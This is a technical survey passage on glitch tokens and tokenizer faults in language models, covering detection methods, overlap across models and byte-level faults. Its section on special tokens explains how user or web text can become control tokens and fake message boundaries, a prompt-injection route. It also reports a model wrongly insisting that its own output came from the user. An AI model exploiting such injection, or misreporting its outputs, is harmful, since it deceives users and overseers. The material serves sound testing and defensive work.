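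Zhang and colleagues' method, GlitchProber, uses the model's internal activity instead. It labels a random 10% of the vocabulary by whether the model can repeat each token. For each of these tokens, it records the attention weights and the values inside the feed-forward layers, the parts of each block that process tokens one at a time. In Llama 2 it uses layers 19 to 28 of 32, because glitch and normal tokens differ most in the later layers. It compresses the measurements to 75 numbers per token and trains a simple classifier on them. GlitchProber then uses the classifier to sort the other 90% of the vocabulary and checks every flagged token with a repetition prompt.

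Zhang and colleagues report a precision of 100%, meaning that every token the tool reported was a real glitch. That follows from the design, because the final check is the same repetition test that defines a glitch. Recall was 64%, so the classifier passed over about a third of the glitch tokens. These figures do not fit the average F1 score of 0.86 in the paper's abstract. F1 combines precision p and recall r:

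$$F_1 = \frac{2pr}{p+r} = \frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.645}{1.645} = 0.78$$

Averaging over several models could only lower this value. The recall figure, from the paper's results section, is the safer one to use.

GlitchProber took 89 minutes per model on average, while testing every token took nearly 27 hours. But the full test had the model write out answers to several tasks. A repetition test needs only one run of the model per token if the tester supplies the beginning of the answer and reads off the probability of the next token. GlitchProber also needs one run per token. For small and medium models, testing the whole vocabulary this way is probably better than using a classifier that misses a third of the glitch tokens.

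Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchMiner*, search for tokens that make the model uncertain. They ask it to repeat a token t, supply the opening of the answer and calculate the entropy of its prediction for the next token:

$$H(t) = -\sum_{v} p(v \mid t)\,\log p(v \mid t)$$

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If the model puts all its probability on one token, the entropy is 0, and if it spreads the probability evenly over 1,000 tokens, the entropy is 6.9. To avoid calculating this for every token, the search starts from one token c and considers its 32 nearest neighbours in embedding space. It estimates the entropy of each neighbour from the gradient at c:

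$$\hat H(t) = H(c) + \nabla_e H(c)\cdot(e_t - e_c)$$

The estimate is accurate only for embeddings close to c, so the search stays local. It tests the eight neighbours with the highest estimates, moves to the one with the highest actual entropy and starts again from there. A token counts as a glitch only if the model's most likely next token is wrong in all three of Wu and colleagues' repetition prompts.

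With 2,000 tests per model, GlitchMiner found an average of 980 glitch tokens across ten models, compared with 886 for Land and Bartolo's norm ranking and 83 for GlitchHunter. The results varied widely between models. The norm ranking found slightly more than GlitchMiner on Qwen2.5-7B (1,893 against 1,839) and was also ahead on Llama-3.1-8B after 1,000 tests, but on the chat version of Llama 2 7B it found only 186, against GlitchMiner's 532. Many of the additional glitch tokens presumably occurred in training often enough to have normal norms, so lack of training may not be why the model fails to copy them.

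GlitchMiner searches for tokens where the model's predictions have high entropy, so it is unlikely to test a token for which the model confidently writes the wrong word. The search also needs gradients, so it works only on open models.

*One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduced GlitchQuiz, a set of repeating, spelling and counting tasks. In a later paper, *GlitchPatch*, Tang and colleagues counted glitch tokens by running these tasks on every vocabulary entry of ten models, up to 262,144 entries per model. Testing every entry removes the need to choose candidates, so any errors come from the tasks and their scoring.

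### Why published rates differ a hundredfold

Tang and colleagues classify between 11.9% (Qwen3.8-27B) and 19.5% (Mistral 7B) of the vocabulary as glitch tokens, while Land and Bartolo usually find 0.1% to 1%. The models differ, but the definition of a glitch token matters much more, as shown by the results for Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, which both have 32,000 vocabulary entries.

| Criterion | Source | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B |
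|---|---|---|---|
| Probability below 1% on every prompt, top 2% tested | Land and Bartolo | 20 | 53 |
| Wrong on all three repetition prompts, 2,000 tokens tested | Wu and colleagues | 532 | 302 |
| Wrong on one repetition prompt, all tokens tested | Zhang and colleagues (Llama 2), Tang and colleagues (Mistral) | 6,425 | 3,058 |
| Wrong on repeating, spelling or counting, all tokens tested | Tang and colleagues | | 6,240 |

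The comparison is rough because the groups used different versions of the models, and some used chat versions. But these differences can't plausibly explain the gap between 20 bad tokens and 6,425.

Part of the gap comes from spelling and counting. Tang and colleagues also give the number of tokens that fail under narrower definitions, and dividing by the vocabulary size gives these rates:

| Model | Fails to repeat | Fails to repeat or spell | Fails any of the three tasks |
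|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.1% | 12.9% | 17.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 7.8% | 10.5% | 12.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 9.0% | 13.4% | 18.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 8.3% | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 6.8% | 9.5% | 11.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 9.6% | 13.8% | 19.5% |

A counting failure may not reveal anything about the token, since models also miscount the letters of common words. Tang and colleagues reply that models pass the counting task on at least 80% of each vocabulary, which they take to suggest that most failures are specific to particular tokens. But a model that was weak at counting in general would also pass on most of the vocabulary, because the letters of short tokens are easy to count and it would fail mainly on long ones.

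The two Llama models offer a better test because they share a tokenizer. The number of tokens that fail only the counting task drops by 56%, from 5,447 in the 8B model to 2,390 in the 70B model, while repetition failures drop by only 14%. The two Gemma models show the same pattern, with drops of 51% and 7%. Counting failures therefore seem to depend heavily on the model's general ability, and repetition failures much less.

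Even without the spelling and counting tasks, the rates are 6.8% to 9.6%, roughly ten times the upper end of Land and Bartolo's usual range. The main reason is probably that Land and Bartolo require a worse failure. If a model's best prediction is wrong but the correct token has a probability of 30%, Tang and colleagues record a failure and Land and Bartolo do not. One badly worded prompt is also enough for a failure in GlitchPatch, whereas Land and Bartolo give the token nine chances across three prompts.

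The choice of which tokens to test also matters. Tang and colleagues test the entire vocabulary, including the incomplete characters that Land and Bartolo exclude. They also require the answer to match byte for byte. A chat model that tidies up a string of spaces or odd punctuation fails this test, even if the token appeared many times in its training data.

Li and colleagues' own rate is in between, at 4.3%. They found 7,895 glitch tokens among the 182,517 entries of three tokenizers. Their paper attributes this count to the repetition task in one place and to failure on any of three tasks in another, so the rate is hard to compare with the others.

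### Choosing a definition

Land and Bartolo's criterion is the best choice for judging how well a tokenizer fits a model's training data. A token meets it if its embedding suggests that it was rare in training and the model fails severely when using it. Few normal tokens meet both conditions. Land and Bartolo recommend that developers apply the criterion to a small trial model before they commit to a vocabulary.

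If a company's product has to copy product codes or database fields, its users will notice a wrong answer whether or not the correct token had a probability above 1%. The tester should therefore run a repetition test on the whole vocabulary, using several wordings and the product's own chat format and settings. A token that fails with every wording, as Wu and colleagues require, is a firm case, but one that fails with only some is still a risk for the product.

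The three-task definition is useful for studying how well a model handles the letters inside its tokens. Because it also picks up general weakness at spelling and counting, it needs a comparison group of common tokens with the same length and script. If the model fails on those almost as often, the tokens on the list are not unusual.

Sometimes a nearby spelling can serve as the control. Li and colleagues asked text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, about the game studio Nitrome and got a sensible answer. When they deleted the space before the name, the tokenizer produced the single token "TheNitrome", and the model wrote about curry dishes. A general weakness in the model is unlikely to explain the change.

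With an open model, a tester can combine the embedding ranking with a full repetition test. Tokens that look under-trained and fail the test are the clearest glitch tokens and the first to check in other models with the same tokenizer. If a token looks normal in the ranking but fails the test, the tester should check the prompt, the scoring and the model's tendencies, such as translating foreign words, before attributing the failure to the vocabulary. A token that looks under-trained but passes may still cause errors in less repetitive text, since the model has had little chance to learn what it means.

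## Testing whether a glitch token carries over to other models

Almost every tested model that reuses another model's vocabulary has glitch tokens, but testers have rarely counted how many of the original model's glitch tokens also fail in the later one. A few shared examples don't show that glitch tokens carry over, because two models that each fail on a tenth of a vocabulary will share some failures by chance.

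### Running the test

Both models must assign the same ID to the same text. If their vocabularies only partly match, as Llama 3's and GPT-4's do, the tester compares only the entries they share. With an open model, the tester can put the ID straight into the prompt. An API usually accepts only text, so the tester has to tokenize the whole prompt and check that the string is still a single token within it.

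The prompt can be very simple. Willison's *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* describes one that tells the model to repeat a string and nothing else. Given this prompt, the two DeepSeek models variously treated the token " Nameeee" as an emoji or a mathematical expression. Both models in a comparison should get the same wording, output limit and scoring rule, and should always pick the most likely next token, so that random sampling doesn't add differences. Chat models also need their own chat formats, so the tester cannot remove that difference.

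The tester should run both models on the whole vocabulary or on the same random sample of it. Trying only the first model's glitch tokens on the second shows how many recur, but not how often the second model fails on tokens that the first one handles well. Testing only garak's list of known glitch strings has the same drawback. It also helps to run one of the models twice, with two wordings of the prompt. If its two lists of failures agree on only 70% of tokens, the tester shouldn't expect closer agreement between the two models.

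### How much overlap to expect by chance

Suppose model A fails on a tokens and model B on b tokens, out of N that both models were given. If the failures are unrelated, the expected number of shared failures is

$$E = \frac{a\,b}{N}$$

In Tang and colleagues' tests of the whole Llama 3.1 vocabulary, the 8B model failed on 22,026 of 128,256 tokens and the 70B model on 15,878, so

$$E = \frac{22{,}026 \times 15{,}878}{128{,}256} \approx 2{,}727$$

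with a standard deviation of about 44. Put another way, the 70B model fails on 12.4% of all tokens, so it should also fail on 12.4% of the 8B model's glitch tokens if the two sets have nothing to do with each other. The overlap could be as large as 15,878. The true figure appears to be unpublished, although anyone who runs both models can count it. The same calculation gives a baseline for other pairs that Tang and colleagues tested:

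| Pair | Task failed | Failures | Shared by chance | Largest possible overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B and 70B | Any of three | 22,026 and 15,878 | 2,727 | 15,878 |
| Llama 3.1 8B and 70B | Repetition | 11,733 and 10,049 | 919 | 10,049 |
| Gemma 4 E4B and 31B | Repetition | 23,464 and 21,740 | 1,946 | 21,740 |
| Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.8-27B | Repetition | 17,377 and 16,884 | 1,182 | 16,884 |

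This baseline is easy to beat, because it treats every token as equally likely to fail. Long tokens, rare scripts and strings of punctuation are hard for any model. If all the Llama failures fell in the harder half of the vocabulary, chance alone would produce 5,454 shared failures instead of 2,727. A fairer baseline divides the vocabulary into groups g of similar length and script and adds up the chance overlaps:

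$$E = \sum_g \frac{a_g\,b_g}{N_g}$$

An overlap above this figure means that the models have trouble with the same tokens, but it doesn't show why. Meta trained the two Llama models on much the same text, so the same tokens are rare for both. To learn about the tokenizer's role, the tester needs a pair of models from different developers.

### The few published overlaps

Li and colleagues published overlaps for three pairs of models, with a percentage "similarity" for each. This percentage is most likely the share of tokens failing in either model that fail in both. If so, the two Llama 2 models share 1,070 of 3,188 failing tokens (33.56%), and their lists have 4,258 entries in total, counting shared tokens twice. The length of each list is unknown, but for a given total, the overlap expected by chance is largest when the lists are equally long, so that case gives an upper limit.

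| Pair | Shared glitch tokens | Similarity | Shared by chance, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B and 13B | 1,070 | 33.56% | 142 |
| Llama 2 13B and Vicuna 13B | 955 | 41.76% | 82 |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 1,827 | 65.04% | 54 |

All three overlaps are far above chance, and the difficulty of the tokens seems unlikely to explain a 34-fold excess in the OpenAI pair. But about two thirds of the glitch tokens found in either Llama 2 model are glitch tokens in only one of them, though Meta made both. If the two lists are about equally long, a glitch token in one has roughly an even chance of being a glitch token in the other, so a list from another model is a useful starting point but doesn't replace testing.

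The paired models are also not independent. Vicuna is a Llama model with extra training, so it inherited Llama's weights as well as its vocabulary. That may be why Vicuna resembles Llama 2 13B more than Llama 2 7B does, though Li and colleagues point to Vicuna and Llama 2 13B having the same number of parameters.

Li and colleagues also put Mistral 7B in the same tokenizer family as Llama 2 because both load through software called LlamaTokenizer, but the vocabularies in the files differ. The difference appears in their own counts, where a set of training instructions called Alpaca comes to 4,861,603 tokens with both Llama 2 models and Vicuna but 4,679,054 with Mistral. A tester who compared these models by token ID would often be comparing different strings.

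In *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*, Tang and colleagues claim more broadly that glitch tokens cause unsafe outputs across model families and even across tokenizers. A different tokenizer will often split the string into several pieces, so the second model receives the same string but never the faulty token. The odd string may well interfere with that model's safety training, but a shared vocabulary can't be the reason.

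### One vocabulary, several developers

Land and Bartolo's survey of open models includes several natural experiments, in which different developers trained models with the same vocabulary. Land and Bartolo counted only severe failures among the most suspicious 2% of tokens.

| Vocabulary | Model | Confirmed | Tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 Medium (0.4B) | 49 | 999 |
| | GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 67 | 999 |
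| | Phi-2 (2.7B) | 103 | 999 |
| | GPT-J (6B) | 200 | 999 |
| GPT-NeoX | GPT-NeoX (20B) | 10 | 993 |
| | Pythia (6.7B) | 14 | 993 |
| | OLMo v1.7 (7B) | 178 | 993 |
| cl100k, slightly modified | StableLM2 (12B) | 138 | 1,997 |
| cl100k, extended | Llama 3 (8B) | 556 | 2,540 |
| | Llama 3 (70B) | 462 | 2,540 |
| | Qwen1.5 (32B) | 2,450 | 2,966 |
| | Qwen1.5 Chat (72B) | 2,047 | 2,968 |

The first two groups fit the data mismatch that Land and Bartolo blame for under-trained tokens, but the models also differ in size and training settings. Other pairs in the survey show how much those differences can matter. Cohere's Command R has 306 confirmed tokens and the larger Command R+ has 75, while Google's Gemma 2B has 3,161 and Gemma 7B has 800. The counts differ about fourfold within each pair, even though the two models share a developer and a vocabulary. GPT-J's count is only three times that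 of GPT-2 XL, so the data mismatch may not fully explain that difference.

The different ranking that Land and Bartolo had to use for GPT-2 probably matters less. When they tried both kinds of ranking on Mistral 7B, one led to 63 confirmed tokens and the other to 53. On OLMo, the counts were 177 and 175.

The OLMo and Pythia models are almost the same size and have the same vocabulary, but OLMo has 13 times as many confirmed tokens. The most likely cause is the difference in training data.

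Pythia and GPT-J allow the opposite comparison. The research group EleutherAI trained both on the Pile, at similar sizes, but gave GPT-J the GPT-2 vocabulary and Pythia one built from the Pile itself. GPT-J has 200 confirmed glitch tokens and Pythia has 14. This is about as close as published evidence comes to isolating the effect of the tokenizer, but the training software also differed, and Pythia's applied weight decay in an unusual way that may have made its rare tokens less faulty. Together with the OLMo result, the comparison suggests that the problem comes from pairing a vocabulary with text it was not built for, rather than from either one alone.

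Land and Bartolo confirmed " SolidGoldMagikarp" in GPT-J and Phi-2 but not in GPT-2. GPT-2 may still be unable to use the token, which may have ranked outside the top 2% or received a probability slightly above 1%.

For cl100k, the best evidence of spread is a set of strings that recur in models from four companies. Models from Alibaba, Stability AI and Meta all inherited " ForCanBeConverted", and Land and Bartolo list "$PostalCodesNL" as a confirmed token in Qwen1.5 and Llama 3. They then tried similar strings on OpenAI's closed models, and every model older than GPT-4o mishandled many of them. Some models wrote a different string and then could not distinguish it from the original, while others began repeating text. Li and colleagues separately found that GPT-3.5 spelled "PostalCodesNL" as "N-O-V-E-M-B-E-R".

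Four companies are unlikely to have trained on identical text, so the vocabulary is probably much of the reason these strings are glitch tokens. The strings may not be typical, because Land and Bartolo chose their printed examples partly for their similarity across models. Their full lists are public, and a tester could count the overlap from them. A token missing from one list may not have been tested, though, so the count should cover only tokens that both models were asked to repeat.

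### Spam phrases in OpenAI's o200k vocabulary

GPT-4o introduced a new vocabulary, o200k, and with it new glitch tokens. Land and Bartolo found several that seem to come from Chinese advertisements, such as " 天天中彩票APP", the name of a lottery app. Nobody outside OpenAI could inspect the embeddings of a model that uses o200k until 2025, when the company released the weights of gpt-oss.

The tester who got a Malayalam word from GPT-5 had picked the Abkhaz word from gpt-oss's embeddings, assuming that a token that looks odd in the open model may be faulty in the closed one. The tokens with the longest embeddings included ordinary English words such as " accordingly" and " code", as well as Abkhaz words, Thai football terms and many Chinese phrases from gambling and adult websites. A search for short embeddings would have missed these phrases. The long embeddings are puzzling because weight decay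 should have shrunk those of unused tokens, and the tester found no full explanation.

The tester then took the 50 Chinese tokens with the longest embeddings and asked five OpenAI models to translate each into English and name its language. Each model had four attempts per token. The published results have 49 rows, and one phrase appears in two of them. Counting the rows gives:

| Model | Right all four times | Two or three times | Once | Never |
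|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 18 | 10 | 2 | 19 |
| GPT-5 mini | 4 | 6 | 7 | 32 |
| GPT-5 nano | 8 | 10 | 3 | 28 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 12 | 13 | 6 | 18 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 10 | 6 | 7 | 26 |

The tester used Claude 4 as a control, and it always answered correctly, so the phrases can be translated. But Claude differs from the OpenAI models in both its training and its tokenizer, so the control doesn't show which of the two explains the different results.

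GPT-5 failed every attempt at 19 of the phrases, and gpt-oss-20b failed every attempt at 18. By chance, about 7 phrases would be on both lists, but 13 were. All five models failed completely on 11 phrases; if their failures were unrelated, we would expect one or two. The open model, gpt-oss-20b, was therefore a useful but unreliable guide to the closed GPT-5. For example, GPT-5 translated "北京赛车女郎" ("Beijing racing girls") correctly every time, while neither gpt-oss model ever did. Each model also had only four attempts at each phrase. A model that is right half the time will fail all four on about one phrase in 16 and get all four right on another one in 16, so some of the differences within the family are noise.

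These figures cover only an extreme group of o200k phrases, which the tester selected for their unusual embeddings. The tester did not compare them with ordinary Chinese tokens of the same length. The task was also harder than repetition, since a model can copy a token without having learned its meaning.

The tester concluded that GPT-5 had probably met the tokens it translated correctly in training, because it receives each phrase as a single ID. The argument is sound, and outsiders can rarely show that a particular string was in a company's training data. But it does not show that OpenAI trained on adult websites, because the same phrases occur on GitHub, in spam pages and in lists of strings for content filters to block. Phrases with more GitHub search results tended to get more correct answers (a rank correlation of 0.448), but this would also happen if GitHub hits merely reflected how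 common a phrase is online. The failures are weaker evidence, because a token the model can't translate may have been absent from the training text or may have occurred a few times without the model learning it.

Some English fragments also carry over unevenly. GPT-4o mini could not spell "CHKERRQ", a name from C code, while GPT-4o sometimes came close. A tester who finds a bad o200k token in one OpenAI model should expect trouble in the others that use that vocabulary, but test each one before reporting it.

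### Odd outputs that probably have another cause

Now that glitch tokens are well known, people suspect them whenever a model writes something strange. Tang and colleagues cite GPT-5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 as proof that the problem persists in recent models. The evidence for GPT-5, the study of o200k, is good, but the evidence for the other two is much weaker.

If the tokenizer causes the failure, the model should fail to repeat a particular token in a plain prompt but succeed when the same letters are split into different tokens. Another developer's model with the same vocabulary should also fail on that token more often than on similar ones.

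The Claude Opus 5 case began with a forum post, *Opus 5 Glitch Text*. A user sent the words "see the below" with a dash on the next line, and the model wrote what looked like another person's message. The user first feared that private prompts had leaked, but later thought Claude was continuing an unfinished prompt. When asked, Claude insisted that the text had come from the user. "See the math proof below" produced a proof, and the trick seemed to work on Opus 4.8 too. Another person saw the behaviour about 70% of the time, and a third failed in more than 30 attempts on Claude's website but succeeded through the API.

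The type of dash mattered, which might suggest a bad token. A blogger tested a related trigger in July 2026 and reported the results in *I sent Claude Opus 5 "- – -" and it wrote me 5k tokens about a cartographer*, on Austin's Nerdy Things. Over 1,369 API calls, the blogger sent Opus 5 short pieces of text, often with no other instructions. Three hyphens produced replies averaging 1,326 tokens, many of them stories or essays, and two hash signs produced even longer ones. Two hyphens and "&lt;hr&gt;", the HTML code for a horizontal line, did not produce such long replies.

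Three hyphens and two hash signs are different strings, but both are markup in Markdown, a common document format. The model seems to have treated them as the start of a document to complete. When the blogger sent a document header that broke off after "layout: post", some replies continued from the last word with "_id:" or "_title:". When a plain sentence broke off mid-word, Claude said all 12 times that the message looked cut off.

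The strongest evidence against a bad token is that the effect disappeared when the instructions changed. With no instructions, three hyphens led to a document in 7 to 10 of 12 calls. With a line telling Claude that it was chatting with a user through a messaging interface, the same hyphens led to a document in 0 of 24. Three hyphens are also among the most common strings on the internet, so they can hardly be under-trained. The model more likely misjudges where the user's message ends, which depends on how it learned the chat format. Nobody seems to have asked Opus 5 to repeat the dash, which would be an obvious check. The blogger also had Claude run the tests and draft the analysis, with a GPT model as reviewer, so an independent repetition would be welcome.

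For GPT-6, Tang and colleagues cite a bug report on OpenAI's developer forum about an endless loop of repeated tokens. Glitch tokens can cause loops, as they did in OpenAI's older models, but so can many other things. In one of the blogger's runs, Opus 5 drafted a suitable answer and then wrote "Done." 27 times and "Final." 23 times before giving it, although "Done" is not a glitch token. To show that the tokenizer caused a loop, a tester would have to find a token in the prompt that triggers it and show that the loop stops when the same text is split differently. This is harder than usual for GPT-6 because its tokenizer is undisclosed.

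GPT-5.5's habit of mentioning goblins is a clearer case, because OpenAI investigated it. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), its models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors with GPT-5.1, and the habit grew over later versions. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reports that OpenAI instructed GPT-5.5 in Codex, its coding app, not to mention such creatures unless they were relevant. OpenAI traced the habit to the incentives it had used in training.

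Even without that explanation, a tokenizer fault would have been an unlikely cause of the goblins. Models struggle to write their glitch tokens, but GPT-5.5 wrote "goblin" correctly and far too often. The habit also grew from version to version, which a tokenizer fault would not easily explain because a vocabulary stays fixed unless the developer replaces it.

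## Checking special tokens, byte fragments and alternative splits of a text

Land and Bartolo's search for glitch tokens leaves out unreachable tokens and tokens that hold only part of a character. These tokens have their own faults, many of which a tester can find with the tokenizer alone.

### Unreachable tokens

The test for unreachable tokens decodes each ID and encodes the resulting text again, but it can give wrong results. Many libraries add a start-of-text token when encoding, so the tester has to turn this off. Llama 2's tokenizer also puts a space in front of every text, so the fragment "ing" comes back as " ing" and wrongly looks unreachable. The tester can avoid this by encoding the fragment after a symbol that never merges with letters, then removing the symbol's ID.

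Some unreachable tokens are harmless duplicates. The Gemma, Llama 2 and early Mistral vocabularies have an entry for every byte as well as one for each common character. The letter "A" therefore has two entries, and the tokenizer uses only one of them.

Other cases are mistakes. Cohere added more than 1,400 emoji tokens to Command R's tokenizer by hand, but Land and Bartolo found that the tokenizer never produces them and that their embeddings are clearly untrained. They report no fix, and making the tokens reachable could do harm because the model would start to receive untrained embeddings. A related group of tokens contains the English flag followed by invisible characters. These came from an open-source program that turns pictures of flags on Wikipedia pages into emoji, and Land and Bartolo fixed the problem there.

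Gemma and Yi have tokens for HTML tags that also looked unreachable at first, because their tokenizers cut the tags into pieces before matching them. Google released a fix for Gemma. 01.AI, the company behind Yi, advised users to avoid the "fast" version of its tokenizer. According to the *Tokenizer* documentation, Hugging Face's Transformers library, which many developers use to run open models, offers most tokenizers in two versions, one written in Python and a faster one in Rust. The two versions should give the same IDs, but Yi's did not.

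The test is more informative when combined with the embedding check for under-trained tokens:

| | Embedding looks trained | Embedding looks untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable | Normal token | Under-trained token, or the released tokenizer joins text that was split in training |
| Unreachable | The released tokenizer splits text that was joined in training | Unused entry, such as Command R's emoji |

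OLMo is an example of the bottom-left case. Its tokenizer cannot produce over 200 tokens for combinations of spaces and line breaks, though many of these combinations occur in the model's public training data. Land and Bartolo traced this partly to an incompatible change in version 0.14 of Hugging Face's tokenizer library. StableLM2 had the opposite problem: tokens that should have been unreachable could be produced. Its developers split numbers into digits, so the multi-digit tokens it inherited from cl100k were untrained. A configuration error left them reachable, and anyone who used that configuration could give the model number tokens it had never learned. Disabling the slow version of the tokenizer fixed the error.

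### How characters break into bytes

Computers store most text as UTF-8, which represents each character by one to four bytes. In the hexadecimal notation that programmers use for bytes, the first byte shows how many the character has:

| First byte | Bytes in the character | Typical contents |
|---|---|---|
| 00–7F | 1 | English letters, digits, basic punctuation |
| C2–DF | 2 | Greek, Cyrillic, accented Latin letters |
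| E0–EF | 3 | Hindi, Chinese, Japanese, Korean |
| F0–F4 | 4 | Most emoji, rare characters |

The remaining bytes of a character are always between 80 and BF. The Hindi letter ट, for example, is E0 A4 9F, and the Chinese character 能 is E8 83 BD.

Byte-level BPE merges frequent pairs of bytes without checking where characters end. Many Hindi letters begin with the bytes E0 A4, so this pair easily becomes a token, although it is only the first two of a letter's three bytes. *UTF-8 Plumbing* (Firestone, Ugare and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a nine-character Sanskrit phrase that cl100k turns into 12 tokens, splitting five of the characters in two. OpenAI's models since GPT-2, Qwen, Llama 3 and OLMo all use byte-level tokenizers. Llama 2, early Mistral models and the first three generations of Gemma use byte fallback, in which every token consists of whole characters, except for single-byte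 tokens reserved for rare characters.

With either design, a model can produce bytes that do not form valid text. Even a correct reply can look wrong if a program displays it token by token, because an incomplete character appears as a replacement symbol, usually a question mark in a diamond. Firestone and colleagues found that several programs for running language models, including vLLM and SGLang, had this bug. The fix is to hold back incomplete bytes until the rest of the character arrives. A tester can check for the bug by asking for a reply in Hindi with a few emoji and comparing the streamed text with the text produced by decoding all the tokens at once.

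Programs that force a model's output to follow a grammar can fail in the same way. Version 0.2.0 of one such program, SynCode, checked whole characters, which made it crash in all 100 trials that asked for a single emoji. The next version checked bytes and never crashed, though the model produced the right emoji only 62% of the time.

A vocabulary can also lack a byte altogether. According to *TokEval* (2026), a set of tests for tokenizers, some BPE training programs start with only the bytes that occur in their sample of text, and later merges cannot create a missing byte. Three of the tokenizers trained on English text for that paper lacked some bytes for this reason.

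StarCoder2's vocabulary lacks the byte F1. When Land and Bartolo ran text containing this byte through the tokenizer, it replaced the byte with the end-of-text token, which normally separates unrelated documents. The model may therefore treat everything before the byte as part of another document. Corrupted or hostile input could trigger this fault, but ordinary text won't, because F1 appears only in characters from a range that Unicode has not yet assigned. A tester should encode at least one character for each of the 243 byte values that valid UTF-8 uses, decode the result and check for lost characters or unexpected control tokens.

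### Unlikely pairs of byte fragments

A byte fragment can cause trouble even if it was common in training. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers*, suspected that a model learns such a token only together with its usual neighbours, so they paired fragments that rarely occur together. In Qwen2.5, for instance, the token E0 A4 is the start of the Hindi letter ट, and the token 9F E8 83 BD contains the last byte of that letter and all of the Chinese character 能. Together they spell ट能.

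Jang and colleagues found between 1,222 and 2,956 incomplete tokens in each of five vocabularies. They paired these tokens and kept only the pairs that mix two scripts and that the tokenizer produces from the combined text, since such strings are probably rare in training. To rule out ordinary glitch tokens, they dropped the half of the vocabulary with the most under-trained embeddings. They then tested up to 100 pairs per model with four prompts, and counted a failure only if the model failed to repeat the string with all four.

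As a control, they tested pairs of complete tokens with similar training indicators. They also retested the original strings, this time split at character boundaries.

| Model | Incomplete pairs that fail | Complete pairs that fail | Same strings, split between characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 0% | 5% |
| Exaone 3.0 7.8B | 77% | 20% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 33% | 0% | 12% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 73% | 1% | 1% |
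| Command R | 49% | 8% | 55% |

The last column is the best evidence about the cause, because only the split of the text differs. Most of the failures disappear for Llama, Mistral-Nemo and Qwen, so the byte fragments are the main cause for those models. Exaone still fails on half the strings, which suggests that the strings themselves are hard for it. Command R does slightly worse with the new split, and Jang and colleagues could not explain why.

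These rates describe strings chosen to be difficult, and few users will type a Hindi letter directly before a Chinese character. But which pairs exist depends only on the tokenizer, so the pairs that failed on Qwen2.5 are a good place to start when testing Qwen3, which uses nearly the same vocabulary.

### User text that becomes a control token

Chat models use special tokens to mark where each message begins and ends. Each of these tokens has a written form, usually a short word between angle brackets. If that form appears in a user's message or in a web page the model reads, the tokenizer may turn it into the real special token. The model receives only token IDs, so it can't distinguish this token from one that the application inserted. A line in a user's message could then look like the end of that message and the start of a new one.

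Software settings determine whether text that matches a special token becomes a control token. In Transformers, the setting is `split_special_tokens`, which is off by default. Hugging Face gives the example of the start-of-text marker `<s>`, which becomes one control token when the setting is off and three ordinary tokens when it is on.

OpenAI's tiktoken has a safer default. Its standard encoding function stops with an error if it finds a special token in the text because, as the programmers note in the source code (GeneNetwork hosts a copy), people could use these tokens to trick a model. According to *encode method*, pub.dev's documentation for a port of tiktoken, a developer can instead have the special token encoded as ordinary text or as a control token. A developer who only wants to get rid of the error could easily choose the control token, which is the unsafe option.

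Encoding the user's text separately as ordinary text and then adding the control tokens by ID is safer than turning on "split_special_tokens" for the whole prompt, which also breaks up the markers that the application needs. PyTorch's torchtune library does roughly this. It has tiktoken treat any marker in the text as ordinary characters, and adds the start and end tokens itself.

The round-trip test for unreachable tokens also works for control tokens, but these should fail it. If a control token's written form encodes back to the same ID, user text can produce that token. The tester should repeat the test through the application, whose settings may differ from the library's defaults. With a closed model, if adding a long marker to a message raises the reported token count by only one, the marker has probably become a control token, although the provider may also remove or rewrite such text.

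Reserved tokens that the developers never used need the same check. Land and Bartolo found 1,542 untrained special tokens in Jamba's vocabulary. If the software recognizes the names of these tokens in a user's text, the user can give the model an untrained token by typing its name.

### When the same text arrives as different tokens

A model may receive text in a split other than the canonical one. This can happen after developers change the tokenizer of a finished model, or when a program stores the model's output as text and later re-encodes it. For example, a model may write "nobody" as "no" and "body", while its tokenizer encodes the word as one token.

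Yan and Murawaki (2025), in *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models*, measured how often this occurs. They generated 1,000 texts of each length with three models and encoded them again. At least one token changed in 53% of the 400-token texts from Llama 2 7B and 66% of those from Qwen2.5 7B. Only about 0.2% to 0.6% of individual tokens changed. The models were base models, with no chat training, and sampled tokens according to their probabilities. A chat model with more conservative sampling settings would probably produce fewer unusual splits.

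Such small changes are unlikely to matter much. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, tried far larger ones, splitting entire English prompts at random or into single characters. They compared the scores of three chat models on 20 benchmarks with their scores on the canonical split:

| Model | Score kept with random splits | Score kept with single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
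| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

The percentages overstate how much ability the models keep, because 11 of the benchmarks are multiple choice and guessing earns points. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions that mostly have four options, random splits cut OLMo's score from 77.0% to 39.6%. The lower score is 51% of the original, but guessing alone would give about 25%. If we subtract 25 points from both scores, OLMo keeps only 28%.

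Most of this robustness appears to come from chat training. When Zheng and colleagues gave base models prompts split into characters, the models wrote misspelled nonsense, though they sometimes seemed to understand the question. This is probably because a base model treats the odd split as bad spelling and continues in the same style, whereas a chat model has learned to answer fluently however the question is written. A tester who checks only the base model will therefore underestimate the chat version's robustness.

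The canonical split of a text doesn't always give the best accuracy. Llama 3.1's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes 100, 000 and 0. Grouping them from the right, as people do, raised the 8B model's accuracy on adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers from 36.5% to 70.2%. The weights were the same, so the tokenizer's grouping caused many of the errors.

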